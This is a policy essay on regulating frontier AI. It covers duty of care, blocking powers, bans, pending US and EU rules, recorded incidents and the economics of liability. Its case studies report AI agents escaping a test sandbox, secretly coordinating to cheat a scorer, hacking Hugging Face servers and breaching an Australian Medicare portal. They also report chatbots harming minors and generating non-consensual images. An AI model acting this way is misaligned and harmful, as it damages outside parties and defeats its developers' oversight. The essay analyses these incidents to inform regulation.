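A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions and leaves it to work out what those are. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar over a bill that might include such a duty for developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

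This kind of rule ages well, since "reasonable" can change with the technology. It also asks for a difficult judgment. American courts have a traditional way to think about it, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the chance of the accident multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a precaution would remove the risk. The developer should pay up to $10 million for that precaution. If the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to $10,000. Experts could disagree by that much about a new model, because there is no long record of accidents from which to estimate the chance. A court can wait until after an accident and ask what the company knew, but a regulator that enforces the duty beforehand has to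 estimate the chance itself or decide whether the company's estimate was careless.

The EU has a similar duty in force for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. SB 53 gives state regulators no comparable access and relies on the attorney general to enforce it in court. Access to a model is useful only if the agency has someone with the expertise to examine it.

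A breach in Europe can bring the same fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. Under the Senate plan, the consequences of a breach depend on details the reports did not settle, especially whether victims could sue. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop of the federal proposal it reviewed, and calls that liability the hardest part to define.

### Power to block or license

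A blocking power can prevent a dangerous release that a fine would only make expensive. The Senate draft would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A separate bipartisan "kill switch" bill was introduced in the House in July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The power would go to the Department of Homeland Security and cover systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's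 *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

"Imminent" and "capable" set very different tests. Evaluators can often show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it in a laboratory. But many capable models may never cause a disaster, because their safeguards hold or nobody with bad intentions gets access, so a power based on capability alone could cover most frontier models. A test of imminence avoids this, but by the time officials can show that disaster is close, it may be too late to act. A more workable test would combine capability with evidence that the safeguards fail.

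Licensing puts the burden on the company to get permission before it acts. OpenAI publicly supported licences for frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Beier and MacCarthy's proposal, described earlier, would revive the idea.

If a regulator has too few staff to finish examining a model, the model goes on sale under a blocking power but waits under a licensing system. Understaffing therefore makes blocking too lenient and licensing too slow. The proposal reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology shows the lenient version. Its central feature is a mandatory test by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block anything, and a developer could release the model if the test ran past a deadline. The institute concludes that the test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Adding a power to block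 would not fix this unless CAISI could also extend the deadline.

The EU's version is closer to a recall. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model or take it off the market, and can fine a provider that refuses. This suits a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It would do much less about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

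### Bans

A ban forbids a practice outright, so the company has nothing to plan or report. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, on December 2, 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added both prohibitions through the Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that delayed the high-risk duties. The AI Act sets its highest fines for banned practices, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

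An investigator can recognize a nudification app without understanding how it works. General image software is harder to judge, because the same tool can retouch a holiday photograph and make a fake nude of a classmate. The regulator then has to decide what the maker should have blocked, and the ban starts to resemble a duty of care. Makers of nudification apps may also be small, anonymous and outside Europe, in which case a fine based on turnover would not deter them. App stores and payment companies may be easier to reach.

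A ban on training models above some level of ability would require the opposite skills. The companies involved are large and well known, but officials would have to find any secret training and measure a model's ability before its training finished. Both bans would rank as the strongest kind of rule, but an ordinary consumer-protection office could enforce much of the first, while no existing agency has shown that it could enforce the second.

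### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these federal bills by early December 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, seven weeks after the 269-page June draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill was in committee in September, with no action since its July referral, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

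Senate negotiators had published no text by September 14. They still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session due before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Moran's reporting bill and the "kill switch" bill had not become law either. Anthropic has since circulated its own draft. Bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass in its last weeks.

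The state laws remain the main binding American rules for frontier models. Both the Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' summary of the House bill names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among those it would displace. Supporters of a single national rule can fairly argue that giving the same few companies three sets of deadlines wastes effort. But the states have already passed their laws, while the federal under secretary, licensed verifiers and federal rules do not exist. If Congress displaced the state laws before the federal rules were ready, large developers would answer to fewer regulators for a time. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules start to work.

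| Kind of rule | What the company must do | What the regulator must be able to judge | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may offer early access to a model | What the model can do, and what score is dangerous | No legal penalty |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and follow the framework | Whether the documents are complete and true, and whether the company kept its word | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3 percent of turnover in the EU |
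| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents within a deadline, from 24 hours to 15 days under the state laws | Which events count, which are urgent, and what a company has left out | A fine, if anyone discovers the omission |
| Required audit | Hire an outside auditor and open its records | Whether the auditor is competent and independent | Depends on the law; a bad finding may carry no penalty of its own |
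| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against serious harm | How likely the harm was and which precautions were worth their cost | Up to 3 percent of turnover in the EU; unsettled in the Senate draft |
| Power to block or license | Stop when ordered, or wait for permission | Whether a model is too dangerous to release, before the harm occurs | Lost sales from the order itself, and penalties for defying it |
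| Ban | Not make, sell or use the forbidden thing | Whether a product or activity falls under the ban, and who is behind it | Up to 7 percent of turnover in the EU, and the loss of the product |

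## Recorded harms and whether a rule would have prevented them

Testing rules against harms that have already happened is fairer than assuming the rules work, which makes almost any rule look useful. For each harm, the questions are what the company would have had to do differently, whether it knew enough at the time to do it, and which kind of rule would have made it act. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 can be used this way to test premise 1, that AI can seriously harm outsiders, and premise 3, that some public rules would reduce the harm.

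### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well AI agents could hack, with each agent in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and used it to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The motive that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

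The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs and by a user of another service. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Record reported that OpenAI came forward five days later. Someone intending harm could have used the same attack to do far more damage.

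OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face in the second week of July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. This account of what the company knew comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behavior, not the company's safeguards or response.

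A ban on hacking would have added little, because breaking into computers is already a crime and nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. A rule that applies when a company releases a model, such as a required test, would have come too late, because the main model involved was for internal research only.

A containment rule would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. It could require a developer to isolate any agent it tests for hacking ability and, if an agent escapes, to stop the test until someone finds out how. OpenAI could have followed the stopping requirement without predicting anything, since it had seen agents on the internet weeks before the attack. The isolation requirement is less certain to work, because the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in a software tool, and a legal duty to isolate them would not have revealed that flaw. The stopping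 requirement also works only if staff recognize an escape, and OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and misjudged it.

Escapes of this kind are now easier to foresee, even if nobody can predict the exact route. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. A detailed rule on agent containment might have been hard to justify in 2024, but lawmakers in December 2026 have several examples to work from.

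### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent was an internal version without a public model's usual safeguards. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. At the Medicare portal it retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

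Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it should have handled its response better.

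The delay had three parts, and each would need a different remedy:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach until OpenAI recorded it internally | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | A duty to monitor agents and review their logs |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
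| The email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 days | Better procedures inside government |

A 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's new law, would have brought the warning forward from September 10 to August 15 at the latest. This is the easiest improvement in any of the four cases, because OpenAI already had the facts and only needed to send an email sooner.

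The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. By itself, a deadline could give a company a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a search on that scale is possible. A rule could require one regularly.

A reporting rule also has to specify who gets the report. Under the American state laws, reports go to state officials, who have no duty to pass them on to the Australian government. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government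 consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's own procedures suited attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed for incidents like this one.

Faster reporting would not have stopped the agent on June 19, but it could have helped prevent the next incident. The Medicare breach happened 18 days before agents began attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had discovered the breach within a few days and been required to explain it to a government, its staff might have reacted differently to the June 27 alert, though nobody can know that. Most of the safety benefit of a reporting rule comes from helping to prevent later incidents in this way.

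### Chatbots and minors

The detailed evidence on chatbots and children comes largely from court filings, whose allegations the companies dispute. Megan Garcia alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024, that a role-playing chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotional and sexualized relationship before he died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

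A second case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, offers more detail about what a company may have known. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in April 2025 sued in San Francisco that August. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

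Individual cases cannot show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide even if the chatbot makes no difference or helps on average. The transcripts can still show that a chatbot responded badly to a particular child, and regulators can address that with a rule without waiting for population statistics.

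The obvious rule is the crisis-hotline requirement that Coglianese and Crum suggest. California has required operators of companion chatbots to have such a protocol since January 2026. But if OpenAI's account is right, this rule would have changed little in the *Raine* case, because ChatGPT had already recommended outside help many times. A duty to respond to repeated flags would have had a better chance of preventing the harm. The company might have to end the conversation, have a trained person review it, or contact the parents of a user it knows to be a minor. Such a rule would cause false alarms and reduce privacy, and some teenagers might stop confiding in anyone. But it would not require the company to predict anything, since the alleged warnings were already in its systems.

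An age limit could have changed the outcome in the *Garcia* case, although some children would still have lied about their age. Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, which suggests it could have done so earlier if a law had required it.

### Sexual images without consent

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations in January 2026.

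The harm in this case is plain and can be explained without a theory of advanced AI. The people in the pictures had not consented and often were not Grok users. xAI could not plausibly say that the misuse was unforeseeable, because websites that make fake nudes had been notorious for years. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of 16 of them, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

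The main federal law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish them knowingly. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, but that requirement took effect only in May 2026. Even if it had applied in January, thousands of strangers could have copied an image before the victim found it. A rule requiring image tools to refuse to make such images would have applied earlier, before an image was made. The EU's new ban, described above, comes close to this for tools that lack reasonable precautions.

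xAI tightened its safeguards within about two weeks of the first wave of complaints, which is good evidence that it could have met much of such a requirement. But Reuters reporters still obtained sexualized images of people in some tests in the following weeks. A rule would therefore probably have prevented a large share of the images, though not all.

### Known dangers and surprises

In three of the four cases, the company had the information it needed to act. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. xAI could see what Grok was posting, and OpenAI's systems had flagged the boy's messages, according to the *Raine* complaint. Rules work well in such situations because they can require a specific act, such as sending a report or refusing a request, and an outsider can later check whether the company did it.

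Unforeseen behavior inside a laboratory is harder to regulate. Legislators could not have banned what the agents did to Hugging Face, because nobody had thought of it, and a general order to prevent all misbehavior would not tell engineers what to do. Containment duties avoid part of this problem, because containment can help even when nobody has predicted the behavior. Australia is considering another approach, a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone foresaw the exact event, but a court would have to decide whether the precautions were reasonable, which is difficult, as it is with a duty of care.

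### Evidence that some feared harms are smaller

Some of the gravest warnings about AI concern biological weapons, but the best experiment on this risk gives regulation less support than its advocates might expect. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

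So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success, made no difference or raised it substantially. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025 and did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. Still, it counts against the claim that a chatbot could already turn a beginner into a capable laboratory worker, and a law based on that claim would have lacked evidence.

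Restricting AI can also harm people, as self-driving cars show. Waymo compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in similar conditions and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes, Fortune reported in November 2026. If that holds, a rule that kept such cars off the road for another year would leave people to be injured in crashes the cars would have avoided. The figures come from the company, but federal regulators have required reports of driverless crashes since 2021, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data. Waymo also needs state permits to operate in California. Its record therefore supports caution about bans and delays more than it supports having no rules. The record is also of little use for judging AI agents, since there is no long human record to compare their failures with.

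### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a broader reason to doubt restrictions on models. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but businesses and hospitals take much longer to adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay leaves time to find and correct problems.

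Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model is the wrong place to stop most misuse, because it has no information about what people will do with its output. A persuasive email may be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, and the text can be identical. The email provider can see that the same message went to thousands of strangers from a suspicious address, so it is better placed to block it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on who may build or have powerful models would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also think such restrictions would concentrate power in a few firms and make society dependent on a few systems, so that one flaw could do damage everywhere. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and want stronger defenses, more technical expertise in government and better monitoring of AI failures. They favor policies that would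 help whether or not AI turns out to be as ordinary as they expect.

The Hugging Face case partly supports them. The victim detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from, as good security is supposed to allow. Services Australia could fix its portal, and the fix will also work against human hackers. But both incidents occurred during internal work, before any customer had adopted the models, so slow adoption gave no protection. Resilience also places much of the burden on the people under attack, who did not choose the risk and may have less money than the company that created it.

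Resilience works best when the victim can recover. An agency can patch a server and restore its files, but a girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her cannot make them forget it. No defense on her part would have prevented the picture, either. For biological weapons, resilience would mean measures such as checking who orders synthetic DNA and preparing for pandemics. These would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the danger, but if they failed, the deaths could not be undone. The argument for resilience is therefore strongest for frequent, repairable harms and weakest for the rare disasters that most worry supporters of strict rules.

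### What past incidents can show about catastrophes

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the frontier laws describe. That is reassuring, but less than it seems. Suppose that each release of a frontier model carries the same small chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that a clean record cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence, which is roughly:

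*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 100 releases without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, the next 100 releases would have about a 95 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. A risk of zero would fit the same record at least as well. The calculation also gives the record too much weight, because it assumes that future models will be like past ones, whereas each generation can do things the previous one could not.

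Near misses provide information that a count of harms leaves out. The Hugging Face attack proved that agents can leave a test environment, work together in large numbers and attack an outside company while their developer misreads the warnings. It did not prove that agents would try to kill people, or that they could. METR and Redwood found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they worked hard to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. A catastrophe would also require other conditions, such as a dangerous skill, access to something vital and the failure of several defenses. Each condition makes a catastrophe less likely, but the conditions may not be independent. A company that misses one warning because its monitoring is poor is more likely to miss others.

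No one can yet calculate how often such incidents occur. The public knows mainly about cases that a company disclosed or a victim noticed, so a rising count could mean more misbehavior or more disclosure. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If a law required those logs to record how many agents ran and how many misbehaved, regulators could begin to estimate the rate of incidents and see whether it was falling.

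## Whether AI companies are unchecked

AI companies face lawsuits, lost customers, resignations and criminal law, so they are not literally "unchecked". Supporters of regulation often use that word as shorthand for premise 2 of their case, that existing checks on companies are too weak. That premise would help explain why OpenAI and xAI were slow to act on what they already knew.

A more useful definition of "unchecked" is a gap between the care a company has reason to take, given everything it stands to lose, and the care the public would want, counting everyone's losses and the cost of precautions. The public does not want unlimited care, because precautions cost money and delay useful products. A company can also be too careful, for instance if it fears bad publicity over a trivial fault. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, allows for errors in both directions but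 finds several reasons to expect too little care from frontier developers, especially over catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Three causes of too little care

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists externalities, information gaps and coordination failures among the standard reasons for regulating any market, and all three apply to AI.

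The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This externality exists even in a year without an attack, because a hospital that fears stray AI agents still has to pay for stronger defenses.

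An AI company knows more about its safety practices than its buyers do. A customer can compare two chatbots' prices and answers, but cannot see whether either company isolated its agents properly during training. If buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, they will not pay more for the well-tested one, and the company that did the testing spends more without earning more. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970. The problem is less severe for faults that customers discover themselves. Trout finds that market forces reinforce the threat of lawsuits mainly for small risks and product accidents, and much less for catastrophes that hurt other people.

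A race between rivals is a coordination failure. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Safety research has a related problem. Trout points out that its initial costs are high and rivals benefit from the results, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. The companies also share a reputation. A disaster at one, which Trout compares to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, could damage the whole industry, including companies that had been careful.

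### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. More testing would cut the chance to 0.5 percent, but the delay would cost the company $300 million. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such chances so precisely. The public's gain from the test is the fall in the chance multiplied by the harm:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $50 billion = $750 million

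That is well above $300 million, so the public would want the test. Now suppose that the company can lose at most $5 billion, because that is all it owns. Its own gain is:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $5 billion = $75 million

The company would spend $300 million to save itself $75 million, so if it cares only about money, it will skip the test. It would run the test only if it would bear at least $20 billion of the harm, since $300 million divided by 0.015 is $20 billion.

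Under Learned Hand's formula, a court would find this company negligent. But the verdict would not change the company's calculation, since it cannot pay more than $5 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

A company's wealth only partly solves the problem. Alphabet, Google's parent, could pay $50 billion, but it would expect to pay less if victims could prove only some of their losses or had only a modest chance of winning. The test would be worth its cost to Alphabet only if the company expected to bear at least 40 percent of the harm.

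In the same example, if the test cost $50 million, even the company with $5 billion would run it, and if it cost $1 billion, the public would not want it either. The company and the public disagree only about precautions that cost between $75 million and $750 million. So to show that AI companies take too little care, a critic has to point to precautions that were worth taking for the public's sake but that the companies had reason to skip. Stopping OpenAI's hacking test at the first escape is a good candidate, because OpenAI would have lost time while much of the benefit went to Hugging Face.

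### How a rival widens the gap

A second company with a similar model now faces the same choice. If only one of them tests, customers worth $400 million move to the one that releases first. To separate the effect of the race from the effect of limited assets, suppose also that each company stands to lose $30 billion if its own model causes the disaster. Testing then costs each company $300 million but reduces its expected losses by $450 million, so either would test if it had no competitor. The table shows a company's result in each case, compared with the case where both skip the test.

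| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Gains $150 million | Loses $250 million |
| Company skips the test | Gains $400 million | No change |

The company is $250 million better off skipping the test, whether or not its rival tests. The rival faces the same figures, so both skip it, although each would be $150 million better off if both tested. The race has raised each company's private cost of testing from $300 million to $700 million. The cost to society is still about $300 million, because when customers switch, one company gains what the other loses. A company in this race would test only if it stood to lose about $47 billion itself, nearly the whole harm.

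Either an agreement that both companies trusted or a law that applied to both would solve this problem. But an agreement works only if the companies already have enough to lose. If each could lose only $5 billion, testing would leave both $225 million worse off even if they did it together, so neither would want to sign. Even an agreement that ends the race may not make the companies pay for harm to strangers.

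OpenAI has described its own position in similar terms. In April 2025 it said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It also promised not to do this lightly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far it could loosen them. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its reasoning, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

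Competition also has benefits. OpenAI's post argues that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition can even reward safety when buyers can tell which products are safer, as with airlines. The example assumes that buyers cannot tell, which is reasonable for training inside a laboratory but less so for a chatbot that thousands of journalists and researchers try on its first day.

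### Lawsuits

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is the most direct way to make a company bear more of the cost. The economist Steven Shavell explained when it is enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know much more about a risk than officials do, because the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. They also tend to be cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. Safety rules have the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might never face a lawsuit because the victims are scattered, the damage appears slowly or nobody can trace its source. Shavell thought the best answer generally combined the two, in proportions that depend on the activity.

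For AI, some of these conditions favor lawsuits and others favor rules. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favors lawsuits and is the basis of the strongest objection to regulation. The cost of inspection matters less than usual because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The possibility of a harm larger than the company's assets favors rules, as does the difficulty of tracing AI's part in an event. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the victims might never find out that a model was involved, or which one.

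Chatbot cases fit the lawsuit model better. The victim knows which product was involved, the transcripts are evidence, and a large company can pay the damages. States have also begun to bring such cases. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users by mid-November 2026. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

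California's case tests whether lawsuits can also deal with harm to people who never used the product. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to the incentive problem in the worked example. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions. Boone reported that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

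The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which legislators wrote for AI. This supports the view that existing law already reaches these companies. Public nuisance law is especially useful because the state can ask a judge to end a danger to the public without first proving that a particular victim suffered a huge loss. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices the suit challenges. If the court agreed, its order would work much like a safety rule for one company, and a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires.

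The size of the penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant found responsible. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which would be too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled users separately, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

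Lawsuits also depend on information that the defendant holds. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A court can force a company to produce documents, but this takes time. California local governments' public-nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. If a case against OpenAI took as long, a judgment would concern models many generations out of date.

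### Insurance

Insurance could in principle make a company pay for the full risk of a disaster before one happens. In the worked example, an insurer covering the whole $50 billion would need to charge about $1 billion without the test and $250 million with it, before adding its expenses and profit. The company would save $750 million on its premium by spending $300 million on the test.

But a company that can lose only $5 billion has little reason to buy that policy. Its own expected loss without the test is $100 million, so most of a $1 billion premium would protect other people. Companies that could not pay for the harm they might do therefore need such insurance most but are the least likely to want it.

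Insurers are also reluctant to sell it, and Trout writes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. A fire insurer with 10,000 houses on its books can predict its yearly claims fairly well, because most fires start independently and there are long records of how often they happen. By contrast, a flaw in one widely used AI model could hit thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers have no long record of AI disasters to set a price from, and a new generation of models can make last year's estimate useless. There are also few customers to share the risk. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, it would take ten years of premiums to cover one $50 billion claim.

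Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones higher premiums and making customers pay part of each loss. Trout doubts that a market able to do this for catastrophic AI risks will form unless the law requires companies to carry insurance. Until one does, insurance mainly discourages companies from causing ordinary losses.

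### Customers, investors and employees

Customers can choose among many AI models, but they seem to have put limited pressure on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that seven weeks after the company admitted its part, it had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Some business customers may have left without saying so, but OpenAI was not facing much of a boycott if it had to turn subscribers away. The theory predicts this, since the agents attacked someone else's servers and ChatGPT worked as well as before.

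Investors could push AI companies toward more caution or less. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Public companies must disclose serious risks to investors and can be sued for misleading them, which would make safety failures more directly expensive. But shareholders who paid a high price for growth may not welcome a long delay.

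Employees are probably the best placed of the three to check a company. They see warnings that customers never see, and experienced safety researchers are hard to replace. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment work. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after its own researchers raised security concerns.

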